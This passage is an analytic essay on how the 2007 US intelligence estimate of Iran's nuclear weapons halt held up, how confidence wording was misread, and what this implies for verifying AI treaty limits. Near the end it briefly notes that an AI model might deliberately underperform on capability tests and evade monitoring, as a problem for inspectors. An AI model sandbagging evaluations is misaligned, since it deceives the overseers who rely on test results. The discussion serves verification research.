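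The site's history also supports the halt. In 2009 David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security thought the older tunnels probably had some other purpose. Ten years later, its *Summary of Report* used archive documents to identify the site as "Al Ghadir", part of the AMAD Plan's secret centrifuge project. Planners expected it to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for at least one or two bombs a year. The site looked much the same in January 2006 as in 2004 and 2005. So Iran apparently started a secret plant for bomb material, left it alone for about two years after the halt, and then went back to it. Its purpose by then is less certain, because a government that expected an air attack on Natanz would also have wanted a second plant underground.

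### Why Iran stopped

The agencies had high confidence that Iran halted the work mainly because of scrutiny and pressure over the exposure of its nuclear work. Later evidence better supports Kissinger's view that the American invasion of Iraq was a likelier cause. The governments that told the IAEA about the halt order attributed it to Iranian concern about the security situation in Iraq and neighboring countries. Albright and colleagues think fear of American strikes and the inspections both mattered.

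The minutes show that the Project 110 committee was already meeting in August 2003, following the defense minister's instructions, so the deadline that the IAEA Board set on 12 September cannot have started the reorganization. ElBaradei's critical report in June or the fall of Baghdad in April could have. Inspections clearly shaped how Iran reorganized, because the committee was preoccupied with traces that inspectors might find, but this does not establish why Iran's leaders wanted to reorganize.

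Arnold and colleagues did not settle why Iran halted the work, and they added more possible causes. Iran had no quick route to fissile material, it may not have wanted to spoil its opening to the Europeans, and members of A.Q. Khan's network were starting to give its secrets to the Americans. With so many plausible causes within months of each other, high confidence in one of them looks too strong. Fingar's admission that the analysts had not finished rethinking Iran's intentions also suggests this.

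### How the American wording changed

American officials stood by the estimate for years. Ronald Burgess, who directed the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in January 2010 that its "bottom line assessments" still held true, though he added that "we don't know what we don't know". In June, CIA director Leon Panetta said Iran would probably need a year to enrich enough of its existing uranium for a weapon. In July, the State Department wrote that Iran's program had been "ordered halted in fall 2003", without giving a confidence level.

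The agencies were then preparing an update, which they had completed by about 2011. Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association predicted in August 2010 that it would acknowledge some continuing research but keep the judgment that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003. The government did not publish even the update's main conclusion. In 2011 and 2012 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was keeping open the option to build nuclear weapons and that the agencies did not know whether it would eventually decide to build them. Both statements would have been true whether or not Iran was still doing some design work.

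Treverton concluded in 2013 that the estimate's main finding had "stood the test of time", and that new information and new reviews of old information had tended to confirm it. He may be right, but the agencies' later restatements of the finding are weak evidence for it, because they were repeating their own judgment without showing what they had learned since.

From 2019 the agencies reported each year, in new wording, that Iran was not then doing the main development work it would need for a "testable nuclear device". They were still using that sentence in early 2024, when FDD (2024), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, complained that they gave little explanation for it. In a report to Congress that July, the agencies left the sentence out and wrote instead that Iran's activities "better position it to produce a nuclear device" if it decided to make one. The Iran Primer's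 *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances* reprinted the text.

FDD's *U.S. Intelligence Assessment Drops Claim That Iran 'Not Currently Undertaking' Nuclear Weapons* (2024) concluded that the agencies no longer believed Iran had paused its weapons work. That goes too far, since an American official told The Wall Street Journal that the agencies did not think Iran was building a weapon. The new wording also resembles a phrase Clapper used in 2012. But the agencies had repeated the old sentence for five years, so they probably dropped it deliberately, most likely because they had seen research that made it hard to defend.

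By November 2024 the agencies had settled on a simpler statement, that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and Gabbard repeated it to the Senate the following March. This statement rules out much less than the 2007 finding. If Iran had halted all weapon design work, as the estimate's footnote implies, it could not have been modeling a warhead. If it was merely not doing the key work for a testable device, it could have been doing some modeling. A country that is "not building a weapon" could be doing almost anything short of assembling one. The agencies did not explain these changes or attach a confidence level to the short public versions.

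### The judgments scored

The table scores the main judgments. "Supported" means that the later evidence fits the judgment and nothing important counts against it.

| Judgment | Grade | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military entities worked on weapons until fall 2003 (A) | High | IAEA findings of 2011, 2015 and 2025; the archive | Supported |
| Iran halted the program in fall 2003, for at least several years (A) | High | The halt order; the end of the AMAD Plan | Supported, if "program" means the AMAD Plan |
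| The halt covered the entire program (A) | Moderate for the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council | Minutes planning further secret work; later modeling | Contradicted, if the minutes are genuine and Iran acted on them |
| Pressure over exposed nuclear work was the main cause (A) | High | Reports that Iran feared the situation in Iraq | Undecidable |
| Iran had not restarted weapon design by mid-2007 (A) | Moderate | Modeling at some time between 2005 and 2009 | Undecidable |
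| Iran had not restarted covert enrichment work by mid-2007 (F) | "Probably", no confidence level | Construction at Fordow from 2006 | Contradicted |
| Iran was keeping its option open (A) | Moderate-to-high | The preserved archive; AMAD staff kept together | Supported |
| Iran had no weapon (A) | Moderate-to-high | No sign of one since | Supported |
| Iran had imported some weapons-usable material (B) | Low, "probably" | A budget for buying it abroad; no known purchase | Undecidable |
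| Iran could make enough uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015 (C) | Moderate, "probably" | Panetta's 2010 estimate; enrichment to 20 percent by 2011 | Supported |
| Iran was doing other research of limited use for weapons (D) | High | The open military research centers | Supported |
| Iran would make bomb uranium at covert sites (F) | Moderate, "probably" | Fordow fits, but Iran is not known to have tried | Undecidable |
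| Iran could not make enough plutonium before about 2015 (G) | High | No sign of reprocessing in 2011 | Supported |
| Iran could eventually build a weapon (H) | High | The finished design in the archive | Supported |

Whether Iran had resumed weapon design work by mid-2007 cannot be determined, because the IAEA gave only a range of years for the modeling, and some or all of it may have happened later.

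At first sight the grades did well. Five of the six high-confidence judgments look right and the sixth is open, while both contradicted judgments carried weaker wording. But this cannot show that the grades were well calibrated. Analysts are well calibrated if, among all the statements they call 90 percent likely, about 90 percent turn out true. That is a property of a long record, and five successes are a very short one. Suppose that high confidence is supposed to mean a 90 percent chance of being right. Analysts who live up to this will get five out of five with probability

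0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Overconfident analysts, who are right only 75 percent of the time when they claim high confidence, will get five out of five with probability

0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24

A perfect score is about two and a half times as likely from the good analysts as from the overconfident ones, so it is only mild evidence that the analysts were good. The figures also assume that the five judgments were independent, but several relied on the same intelligence and would have failed together if it had been false. If the five amount to only two independent tests, the probability of a perfect score is 0.81 for the good analysts and 0.56 for the overconfident ones, so the score hardly separates the two groups.

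The failures are no more informative. An analyst who uses "probably" to mean 70 percent should be wrong three times in ten, so one wrong judgment about Fordow is consistent with good calibration. But the agencies gave no percentages to test, and a judgment based on poor evidence can still turn out to be true.

The judgments also differed in difficulty. Seeing that Iran had the industrial capacity to build a weapon eventually took little skill, so that judgment should earn less credit than a correct one about a secret order. Finally, the score depends on whether readers take the footnote literally, a choice the analysts left to them. If they do, the estimate's most famous judgment counts as contradicted, and the high-confidence record drops to four out of five.

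## How confidence wording is understood, lost and better written

The estimate is hard to score partly because nobody outside the agencies knows whether "high confidence" in the halt meant that it was very likely or that they had good evidence for it. Their page of definitions kept the two ideas apart, but the analysts often merged them in the judgments, and many people who repeated the finding dropped the confidence grade altogether.

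### Two scales that sound like one

In 2007, the year of the estimate, Hayden briefed Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, use the episode to show that likelihood and confidence can differ. The analysts were virtually certain that the site was military. But they could find no reprocessing plant and no weaponization work, so Hayden told Bush he had only low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. By Hayden's account, Bush answered that he would not strike, because his preemption policy required an imminent threat and low confidence made one very hard to claim.

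Hayden's grade was understood there, perhaps because he was in the room to explain it. Specialists do not agree that it makes sense to pair near certainty with low confidence. The National Intelligence University researchers gave "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow", stated with low confidence, as an example of nonsense. Hayden's judgment was still sensible, because an analyst can be nearly sure of something on general grounds while having little evidence about the case itself. A doctor does this when she tells a patient, before running any tests, that he very probably does not have a rare disease. General grounds rarely make an invasion on a particular day almost certain, so the pairing does look absurd in the Sylvania example.

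President Obama met the same problem in spring 2011, when officials were debating whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) reports that the officials' estimates ran from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent, and that Obama found the discussion confusing and even misleading. In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that Obama ended up treating the question as a coin flip, which gave the most weight to the least credible estimates. Friedman would have preferred a weighted average of people's views, followed by a separate statement of how confident they were in it.

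Suppose the estimates are 40, 60 and 95 percent, and the president trusts the source of the highest one twice as much as either of the others. The weighted average is

(40 + 60 + 2 × 95) / 4 = 72.5 percent

The weights are invented, but the result is far from 50-50. An average also hides the disagreement, which is one reason to report confidence separately.

Friedman and Zeckhauser went further in the 2017 paper and argued that "confidence" itself lumps together three things that a decision maker would want to know separately:

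- how much reliable evidence there is about the particular case, as opposed to general assumptions
- how far reasonable people could disagree about the answer
- how much the answer might change if the analysts kept working

A single grade cannot convey how differently the judgment on Iran's halt would have rated on its evidence, the agreement among agencies and the chance of revision. The evidence was apparently good, but the agencies disagreed about whether the halt was complete. They had also just reversed their view of the program within five months of getting new intelligence, so readers had some reason to think they might change it again.

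### Can officials use the distinctions?

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested this on 223 people at the National War College, mostly mid-career military officers, with about a third from civilian agencies. Each read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In each case, the researchers randomly varied the probability that the intelligence was right by 15 percentage points. They also used plain words to vary each of the three kinds of confidence. In the hostage case, for example, the analysts had either "little" or "a large amount of" reliable evidence. The officials then rated on a seven-point scale whether decision makers should approve the action and whether they should gather more information first. They also rated whether acting would be ethically problematic and whether it would be hard to defend in public.

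Probability, disagreement and the prospect of new information each had a statistically significant effect on support for acting. The effect of the evidence's reliability narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The officials also combined the information sensibly. When the analysts said that further work could change their view, the officials wanted to wait whether or not the analysts disagreed with each other. Average support for delay was 5.32 with disagreement and 5.19 without it. When the analysts expected further work to change little, disagreement mattered much more. Average support for delay was then 5.01 with disagreement and 4.31 without it.

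In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online each made ten political forecasts and rated their confidence in all three senses. They gave the same rating on all three only 17 percent of the time. The differences also varied with the question in a consistent way, so the answers were probably not random.

The officials in these experiments handled statements like "little reliable evidence" well, but nobody asked them to interpret the label "moderate confidence", so the results don't show that the agencies' grades work. The officials also read a short, complete paragraph with no headline above it. The experiments mainly support replacing the label with the plain words it stands for.

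### What "probably" means to different people

Readers interpret likelihood words differently. One may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50 percent and another at least 75 percent, according to the research review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. Each person interprets the words fairly consistently, though some studies cast doubt even on that. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that readers tend to underestimate the probabilities meant by words for high likelihood and overestimate those meant by words for low likelihood. Giving them an official table of definitions helped only slightly.

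Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran an online experiment with 924 people using the American intelligence agencies' current scale of probability words. One group saw the official percentage range in brackets right after each word. A second could click to open the full table, a third could hold the mouse over the word to see the range, and a control group saw only the word. Agreement between readers' interpretations and the official range averaged 66 percent with the brackets and 32 percent in the control group. The other two formats made no substantial difference.

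In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, David Mandel and Daniel Irwin reanalyzed the data. They objected that the original measure penalized readers whose interpretation was narrower than the official range but fell entirely within it. Their measure showed higher agreement in every format, but agreement was still higher with the brackets. The Iran estimate's page of definitions, a few pages before the judgments, was therefore probably close to useless, even for people who had the whole document.

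Probability words also point the reader toward one outcome. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, notes that "it is possible" draws attention to something happening and "it is doubtful" to its not happening. The analysts wrote with moderate confidence that Iran "had not restarted" its program. They could perhaps have described the same evidence as leaving a real chance that Iran had restarted it, and many readers would have taken that as a warning.

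### What Directive 203 requires now

Intelligence Community Directive 203 contains the American rules on this wording. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) replaced the first version, which took effect in June 2007. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community website, the director approved the standards again in June 2023. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes the directive, with a note that all such policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

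The directive attaches percentages to the likelihood words, which the agencies had not done in 2007:

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

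It also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. This rule began as guidance that Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, issued in 2013 after senior readers complained about confusing statements. Several of the Iran judgments would break the rule, such as the one made "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" weapons-usable material.

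The estimate's first sentence, however, would pass, because it expresses high confidence in the halt but states no likelihood. The directive tells analysts to explain both kinds of uncertainty for major judgments, but it also refers to consistency "regardless of whether likelihood or confidence expressions are used", which seems to allow one without the other. The current directive therefore does not clearly prohibit the most misread sentence in the estimate.

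Two other standards apply to that sentence. One is to put the main message up front, and the other is to explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. In 2007 the agency heads opened with what had changed. An editor applying the directive's current text could fairly object that the change and the main message are different, though the directive has no rule about readers who don't already know the subject.

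The directive does not define high, moderate and low confidence. The National Intelligence University researchers found that agencies disagreed on the criteria and that analysts seemed to default to "moderate" for most products, in which case the grade gives the reader very little information. The 2015 rule did not end the confusion, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. The researchers were willing to consider dropping confidence levels. The Defense Intelligence Agency had tried an alternative in 1976, using percentages for the judgment and letters for the quality of the sources, but discontinued it.

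Putting the two scales in separate sentences helps readers understand each one, but anyone who quotes only the first sentence leaves out the confidence level. In 2007, the confidence level was at least part of the widely quoted sentence.

### How the grades disappeared

The phrase "We judge with high confidence that" was in the same sentence as the judgment, but people still dropped it because the words after it form a complete sentence.

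Even careful writers lost some of the wording. In his guide for Congress, Best reported the agencies' assessment that the program "was halted primarily in response to international pressure". The analysts had written that it "probably was halted" for that reason, so his quotation is accurate but leaves out "probably". The slip is less serious because they gave the same cause with high confidence elsewhere. On the next page he wrote that Iran "ended its nuclear program", which omits "weapons" and changes "halted" to "ended". Earlier in the guide, however, he had quoted the estimate's opening sentence correctly, with both confidence grades. Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association complained in 2010 about careless misreadings of estimates, but his own summary gives the halt without a confidence grade, though he kept the definition and the dissent.

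The State Department's version matters most because it appeared in a formal report on other countries' compliance with arms control agreements. In July 2010 the department wrote that Iran had had a "comprehensive nuclear weapons development program that was ordered halted in fall 2003". Thielmann noted that the department stated this "flatly". The sentence gives no confidence grade, does not define the program and does not mention that two bodies doubted the halt was complete. "Comprehensive" describes the program, but a reader could easily take it to describe the halt as well.

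"Ordered halted" is better than the estimate's wording in one respect, because it describes an instruction. The later evidence suggests that Iran's leaders gave that instruction and that some of the work continued anyway.

### What a compliance report may do with an estimate

The department's 2005 report had reached a much stronger legal conclusion, that Iran was violating Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by pursuing an effort to manufacture nuclear weapons and by seeking and receiving help with it. The report based this largely on the scale and secrecy of Iran's nuclear work, its procurement channels, its failures to report to the IAEA and the weak economic case for the program.

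The 2007 estimate undercut the present tense in this finding, since it judged that the weapons work had stopped almost two years before the 2005 report. But it strengthened the case that Iran had broken the treaty before then, because the agencies now had high confidence that military entities had been working on weapons until fall 2003. In 2005 the department had inferred a weapons effort mostly from activities with other possible uses.

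In a compliance report, the State Department can legitimately apply the words of the treaty to the analysts' judgments of fact and reach a legal conclusion, which the analysts did not do. That conclusion can be a plain yes or no. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's comparison with criminal trials, a jury returns a verdict without a percentage, and people accept this because they know that the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt and that the evidence has to be concrete. A yes-or-no compliance finding, like a verdict, does not make the evidence behind it more reliable.

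The 2010 sentence has neither a confidence grade nor a standard of proof. By leaving out the grade, the department in effect presented a judgment as fact. It could have written that the agencies had high confidence that the known work had halted, that two bodies had only moderate confidence that the halt was complete, and that on this evidence the department did or did not find a breach of Article II during a stated period. The legal conclusion would then be as firm as the department wanted, and readers could still see the evidence behind it.

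### More context

According to Treverton, McConnell later concluded from the affair that agencies should always try not to publish key judgments, but should write them "with full context" in case somebody publishes them anyway.

The first lesson had already failed, because the White House had overruled the agency heads and published the text. Treverton's advice to assume that key judgments will become public one way or another is safer.

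The second lesson is right but vague. The estimate gave context in a scope note, a footnote and the second half of its first sentence, but most of the press left it out. Pillar told the Brookings audience that readers turn intelligence judgments into a strict one or zero, and will keep doing so whatever analysts do. He thought the 2005 assessment had suffered in the same way, because people fixed on the word "determined" and ignored the rest of the sentence. If he is right, context has to go into the main statement, because adding it afterward will not help much.

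McConnell did roughly this in his February 2008 testimony, which was clearer than the estimate but came two months late.

Treverton's "flashing light warning" about Iran's civil program, at the top of the scope note, would have helped officials and the more patient journalists. But the footnote already stated that the agencies did not mean Iran's declared civil work, and few people repeated it. Few would probably have repeated a warning in a separate paragraph either.

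He preferred a broader estimate because he thought policymakers were really asking how worried they should be about all of Iran's nuclear activities. He also recalled that in the 1990s the National Intelligence Council for a time replaced the key judgments with a "president's summary". The council's vice chairman and a few staff wrote it outside the usual line-by-line review, and promised to be faithful to the estimate without following its structure. Such a summary could be much easier to read, but it would also invite the suspicion that followed the 2002 paper on Iraq. As a compromise, the agency heads could approve a plain public paragraph at the same meeting as the estimate, although this would add drafting to an already slow process.

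### Hadley's chart

Hadley suggested to Treverton that the agencies link their confidence to the consequences of each question. He imagined a pie chart of everything the United States would like to know about an issue, with each slice sized by its importance and marked to show what the agencies did and did not know. "Is Iran weaponizing?" would have been a significant slice, but smaller than "Is Iran enriching?" Treverton also describes a scattergram that plots the likelihood of an event against its importance.

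The pie chart would have quickly shown that enrichment mattered more to the timetable than the halted work, a point missing from the key judgments. Deciding how big to make each slice would be hard, because importance depends partly on policy and Directive 203 requires analysts not to shape their assessments to a policy viewpoint. A president who wanted to attack Iran might size the slices differently from one who wanted to negotiate. The sizes would also change over time. By 2025 building the device had become the slower step, so the weaponization slice should have been much larger.

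The scattergram is better because it separates likelihood from importance, so an official can disagree about one without disputing the other. It still needs a way to show confidence, perhaps a larger or fainter dot. Neither chart would help the public much, since reporters and politicians quote sentences. Hadley's idea seems more useful for briefing a president than for the problem he faced that December.

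### Publishing later

Fingar argued in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* that the aftermath strengthened the case for delaying the release of most intelligence assessments and protecting the identities of the analysts who write them. Delay would partly shield analysts from personal attacks and let people judge a finding after the political fight had died down.

But Fingar also found it hard to disagree with Bush's reason for publishing, that the United States owed other countries the correction. Delay would have left the public American position based on a judgment the agencies no longer held. It also might not have worked, since Pillar put the chance of a leak within several months at about 98 percent.

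The government later kept the update to the estimate secret, and the response is some evidence against Fingar's argument. Thielmann complained that the public would have to guess what the agencies believed and would stay vulnerable to anyone who wanted to misrepresent it. Delay therefore makes most sense for assessments on subjects where officials have made no public claims, and they had made many about Iran.

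### The first paragraph, rewritten

The remedies suggest a rule for the opening paragraph, which is that each sentence should still be true and reasonably complete if somebody quotes it alone. The phrase "nuclear weapons program" has to go, because it needs a footnote. Each likelihood should sit next to its percentage range, since that is the only format that clearly worked in the Wintle experiment. Confidence goes in its own sentence, as Directive 203 requires. In the language of 2007, the result might look like this:

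> Iran is openly enriching uranium, which is the slowest step toward a nuclear weapon. Iran will probably (55 to 80 percent) be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. We have moderate confidence in those dates. Iran very likely (80 to 95 percent) stopped its secret work on designing a nuclear weapon in fall 2003. We have high confidence in this judgment, because more than one source supports it. Iran probably (55 to 80 percent) stopped its secret uranium work at the same time. Iran probably (55 to 80 percent) had not restarted any of this secret work by mid-2007. We have only moderate confidence in the 2007 judgment, because we might not detect a restart quickly. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council have only moderate confidence that Iran stopped all of its secret weapons work. We do not know whether Iran now intends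 to build a nuclear weapon.

A headline writer would probably still have picked the fourth sentence, and "Iran stopped designing a bomb in 2003" would have been a fair headline. A quotation that dropped the confidence sentence would still include the likelihood, which seems the better one to keep. A reader who is told that something is 80 to 95 percent likely knows roughly how far to rely on it, whereas people had to guess how far to rely on "high confidence" alone.

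The rewrite is about 160 words long, while the original is about 90, or 130 with its footnote. The rewrite also leaves out the judgment that Iran was keeping its options open and the one that mattered most for diplomacy, that pressure had caused the halt.

It would also have made officials who knew the 2005 assessment read to the fourth sentence to learn what had changed. Members of Congress who feared war might well have accused the agencies of hiding the finding that made war harder to justify.

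The percentages for the halt and for mid-2007 are guesses, because the agencies published no likelihoods for them. Agreeing on percentages would take the agencies a long time. Pillar supposed that the original first sentence alone had taken about 16 hours to negotiate. If one agency thought the halt 75 percent likely and another 95 percent, the text would have to give both figures, making the paragraph even longer.

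Numbers might also affect the people who use them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, found in experiments that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information. But producing the numbers themselves worsened the professionals' overconfidence. Friedman's later study of about 2,000 officials, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), also found widespread overconfidence, though some scholars expect intelligence cultures to produce underconfidence. An agency that wrote "80 to 95 percent" would need to track how often it was right.

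Admitting that the agencies might not detect a restart quickly would also give Iran useful information. The published estimate left out that admission, and a security officer would probably have cut it from the rewrite too.

Rewording the estimate would not have improved the evidence behind it. If Iran was already building the plant near Qom by mid-2007, the seventh sentence of the rewrite is as wrong as the original judgment, but the error would at least be in one identifiable statement that the agencies had given a 20 to 45 percent chance of being false. An experiment could test whether the rewrite would leave people better informed by giving half the participants each version and asking them whether Iran was still working on the slowest step toward a bomb.

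## What the case implies for findings that an AI limit was breached

Clearer wording would help whenever analysts have to judge a secret program from partial evidence, and some of those programs may soon involve AI. Campaigners, researchers and several leading AI companies are proposing limits on what developers may build. If governments adopt such a limit, somebody will have to judge whether a state or company has broken it.

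Nobody appears to have published a comparison between the Iran estimate and findings that an AI limit was breached. The nearest work is *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), in which Mauricio Baker drew lessons from more than fifty years of nuclear verification. But Baker mostly studied how parties check a treaty they have signed, whereas the estimate was one government's judgment about work that another government denied. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on monitoring devices for AI chips, comes closer on one point, because it predicts that intelligence agencies would search for breaches of an AI agreement as they have searched for undeclared nuclear sites. One of its examples is the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar, a partly worrying precedent because Israel bombed it in 2007 before inspectors had seen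 it. The lessons below are inferences from the Iranian case, and nobody has tested them on a real AI agreement.

### What there would be to judge

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organizers do not endorse any particular list, but their examples include bans on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons and on developing systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization. They suggest that a body modeled on the IAEA could verify compliance.

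A ban on giving machines launch authority and a ban on AI systems that can improve themselves would need different kinds of evidence. The first concerns a government's conduct, while the second concerns a system's capability, which inspectors would have to infer from tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that where the governments it covers prohibit anything, they mostly prohibit uses. The international debate, however, is largely about capabilities.

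A third approach is to limit the size of training runs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

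Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six ways to check compliance:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They found that the methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, but that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. An early AI agreement would therefore depend heavily on the kind of evidence the analysts had about Iran.

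Companies already make hedged judgments about their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model could. According to the organizers of the Global Call, companies' own 2025 ratings of their newest models' potential for biological misuse ranged from medium to high.

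In the latest proposal, from November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies set common limits using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Pachocki applied the measure to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss. Companies would promise not to cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

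In *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

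In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the data but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized the other two in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A company could easily make its loss figure worse without weakening the model, and a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models act against human intentions.

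### Defining the banned activity

The estimate's footnote let the analysts report a halt while enrichment continued. Perkovich (2007) wrote in *Assessing the NIE*, the day after the release, that Iran's leaders seemed to have realized they could gain impressive capabilities by staying within the rules.

A limit on pretraining loss would have the same gap. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored only 137 on a composite index of capability, against 149 for o3. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable. GPT-4o had roughly the same loss as o3 but scored 127. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning.

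So an inspector could truthfully report that a company had stopped all pretraining beyond the limit while its models kept improving. A headline writer would shorten this to "company halts AI development", much as journalists in 2007 dropped the word "weapons". Vladimir Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If that holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure whether it holds, because companies under a limit would presumably put more effort into methods other than pretraining.

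Limits on computing power have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely more on other methods, which regulators often do not count. One of these is distillation, in which one model learns from another's output.

A finding on AI could follow McConnell's testimony of February 2008 and report separately on pretraining, reinforcement learning, copies of the model and its use. Anything the definition leaves out should be in the same sentence as the finding, as in "The company has stopped pretraining beyond the limit and is still improving the same model by reinforcement learning."

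A limit that applies to several companies also needs a common unit. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that their levels are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data. Without a shared test, nobody could tell which companies had crossed a common limit.

### A finding about an invented state

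Suppose a state called Veldia has joined a treaty with the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. In January it secretly began a training run that was planned to use 5 × 10²⁴ operations. It stopped the run on 14 March, after 3 × 10²⁴ operations, when inspectors asked about the power use of one of its data centers. Analysts cannot locate 2,000 of its H100s, a common type of AI chip.

The pacing question is how quickly Veldia could finish the run. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization in their cost estimates, which gives about 10¹⁵ for each chip. The remaining training would take

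2 × 10²⁴ / (2,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 12 days

On 1 April the analysts might write:

> Veldia probably (55 to 80 percent) still has a copy of the banned AI model that it partly trained this year, and could finish training it in about two weeks on chips we cannot locate. We have moderate confidence. Veldia almost certainly (95 to 99 percent) trained this model past the treaty limit between January and March. We have high confidence, because power records, chip purchases and two employees' accounts agree. Veldia very likely (80 to 95 percent) stopped that training run on 14 March. We have high confidence, because the data center's power use fell that day. Veldia probably (55 to 80 percent) had no second banned run under way at the time. We have low confidence, because we cannot locate some of its chips. Veldia very likely (80 to 95 percent) has not restarted the run it stopped. We have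 low confidence, and this judgment will be out of date in two weeks. We put the chance that Veldia is doing banned training today at about 30 percent. We do not know whether its leaders intend to resume.

The breach, the halt, its completeness, a restart and intent each get their own statement, instead of sharing one lettered judgment as they did in 2007. The analysts themselves should also combine the judgments. Suppose their ranges stand for a 0.75 chance of no second run and a 0.93 chance of no restart. The chance that Veldia is doing neither is 0.75 × 0.93 ≈ 0.70, which leaves a 30 percent chance that it is doing at least one.

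Veldia's past breach is also easier to establish than Iran's, which depended on the undefined word "manufacture". The limit is 10²⁴ operations, so a finding of fact that Veldia passed it nearly settles the legal question too. Numerical limits have this advantage even though they measure the danger poorly.

The judgment on completeness deserves the most care, because later evidence casts doubt on the matching judgment about Iran. Baker and colleagues reason that a state that wants to cheat will pick the route where it is least likely to get caught, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detection on that route. If inspectors would detect 95 percent of banned runs in declared data centers but only 30 percent in hidden ones, they should expect to catch a careful cheat about 30 percent of the time. Finding nothing in the declared centers would be little evidence that the country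 as a whole was complying.

### Testing for deception

Veldia's two employees, like the Iranian officials the Americans overheard, could be sincere and still not know about work elsewhere. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well whistleblowing and interviews would work, because a determined government might divide up the knowledge and choose loyal staff for the secret work. They also note that paying whistleblowers could encourage false accusations, and suggest paying only for independently confirmed claims. A rival company would also have a motive to plant an accusation.

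Loss figures would be easier to fake than intercepted conversations. Faking the Iranian conversations would have required many people to keep up the deception for years, whereas according to Kaplan a company could worsen its loss figure just by changing how it trains. Inspectors who accepted that figure would sincerely but wrongly report compliance. They would also need to measure the model's performance on tasks, and Kaplan recommends tracking the capability of the finished model.

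Unlike a centrifuge, a capable AI model might deliberately do badly on a test, a possibility the Iran analysts never had to consider. Kaplan wants companies to track how well their models can evade monitoring. A finding that a model lacks a banned capability should therefore be reported with whether the testers looked for deliberate underperformance, and a poor score deserves less confidence if the model is good at evading monitoring.

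### Where the analogy fails

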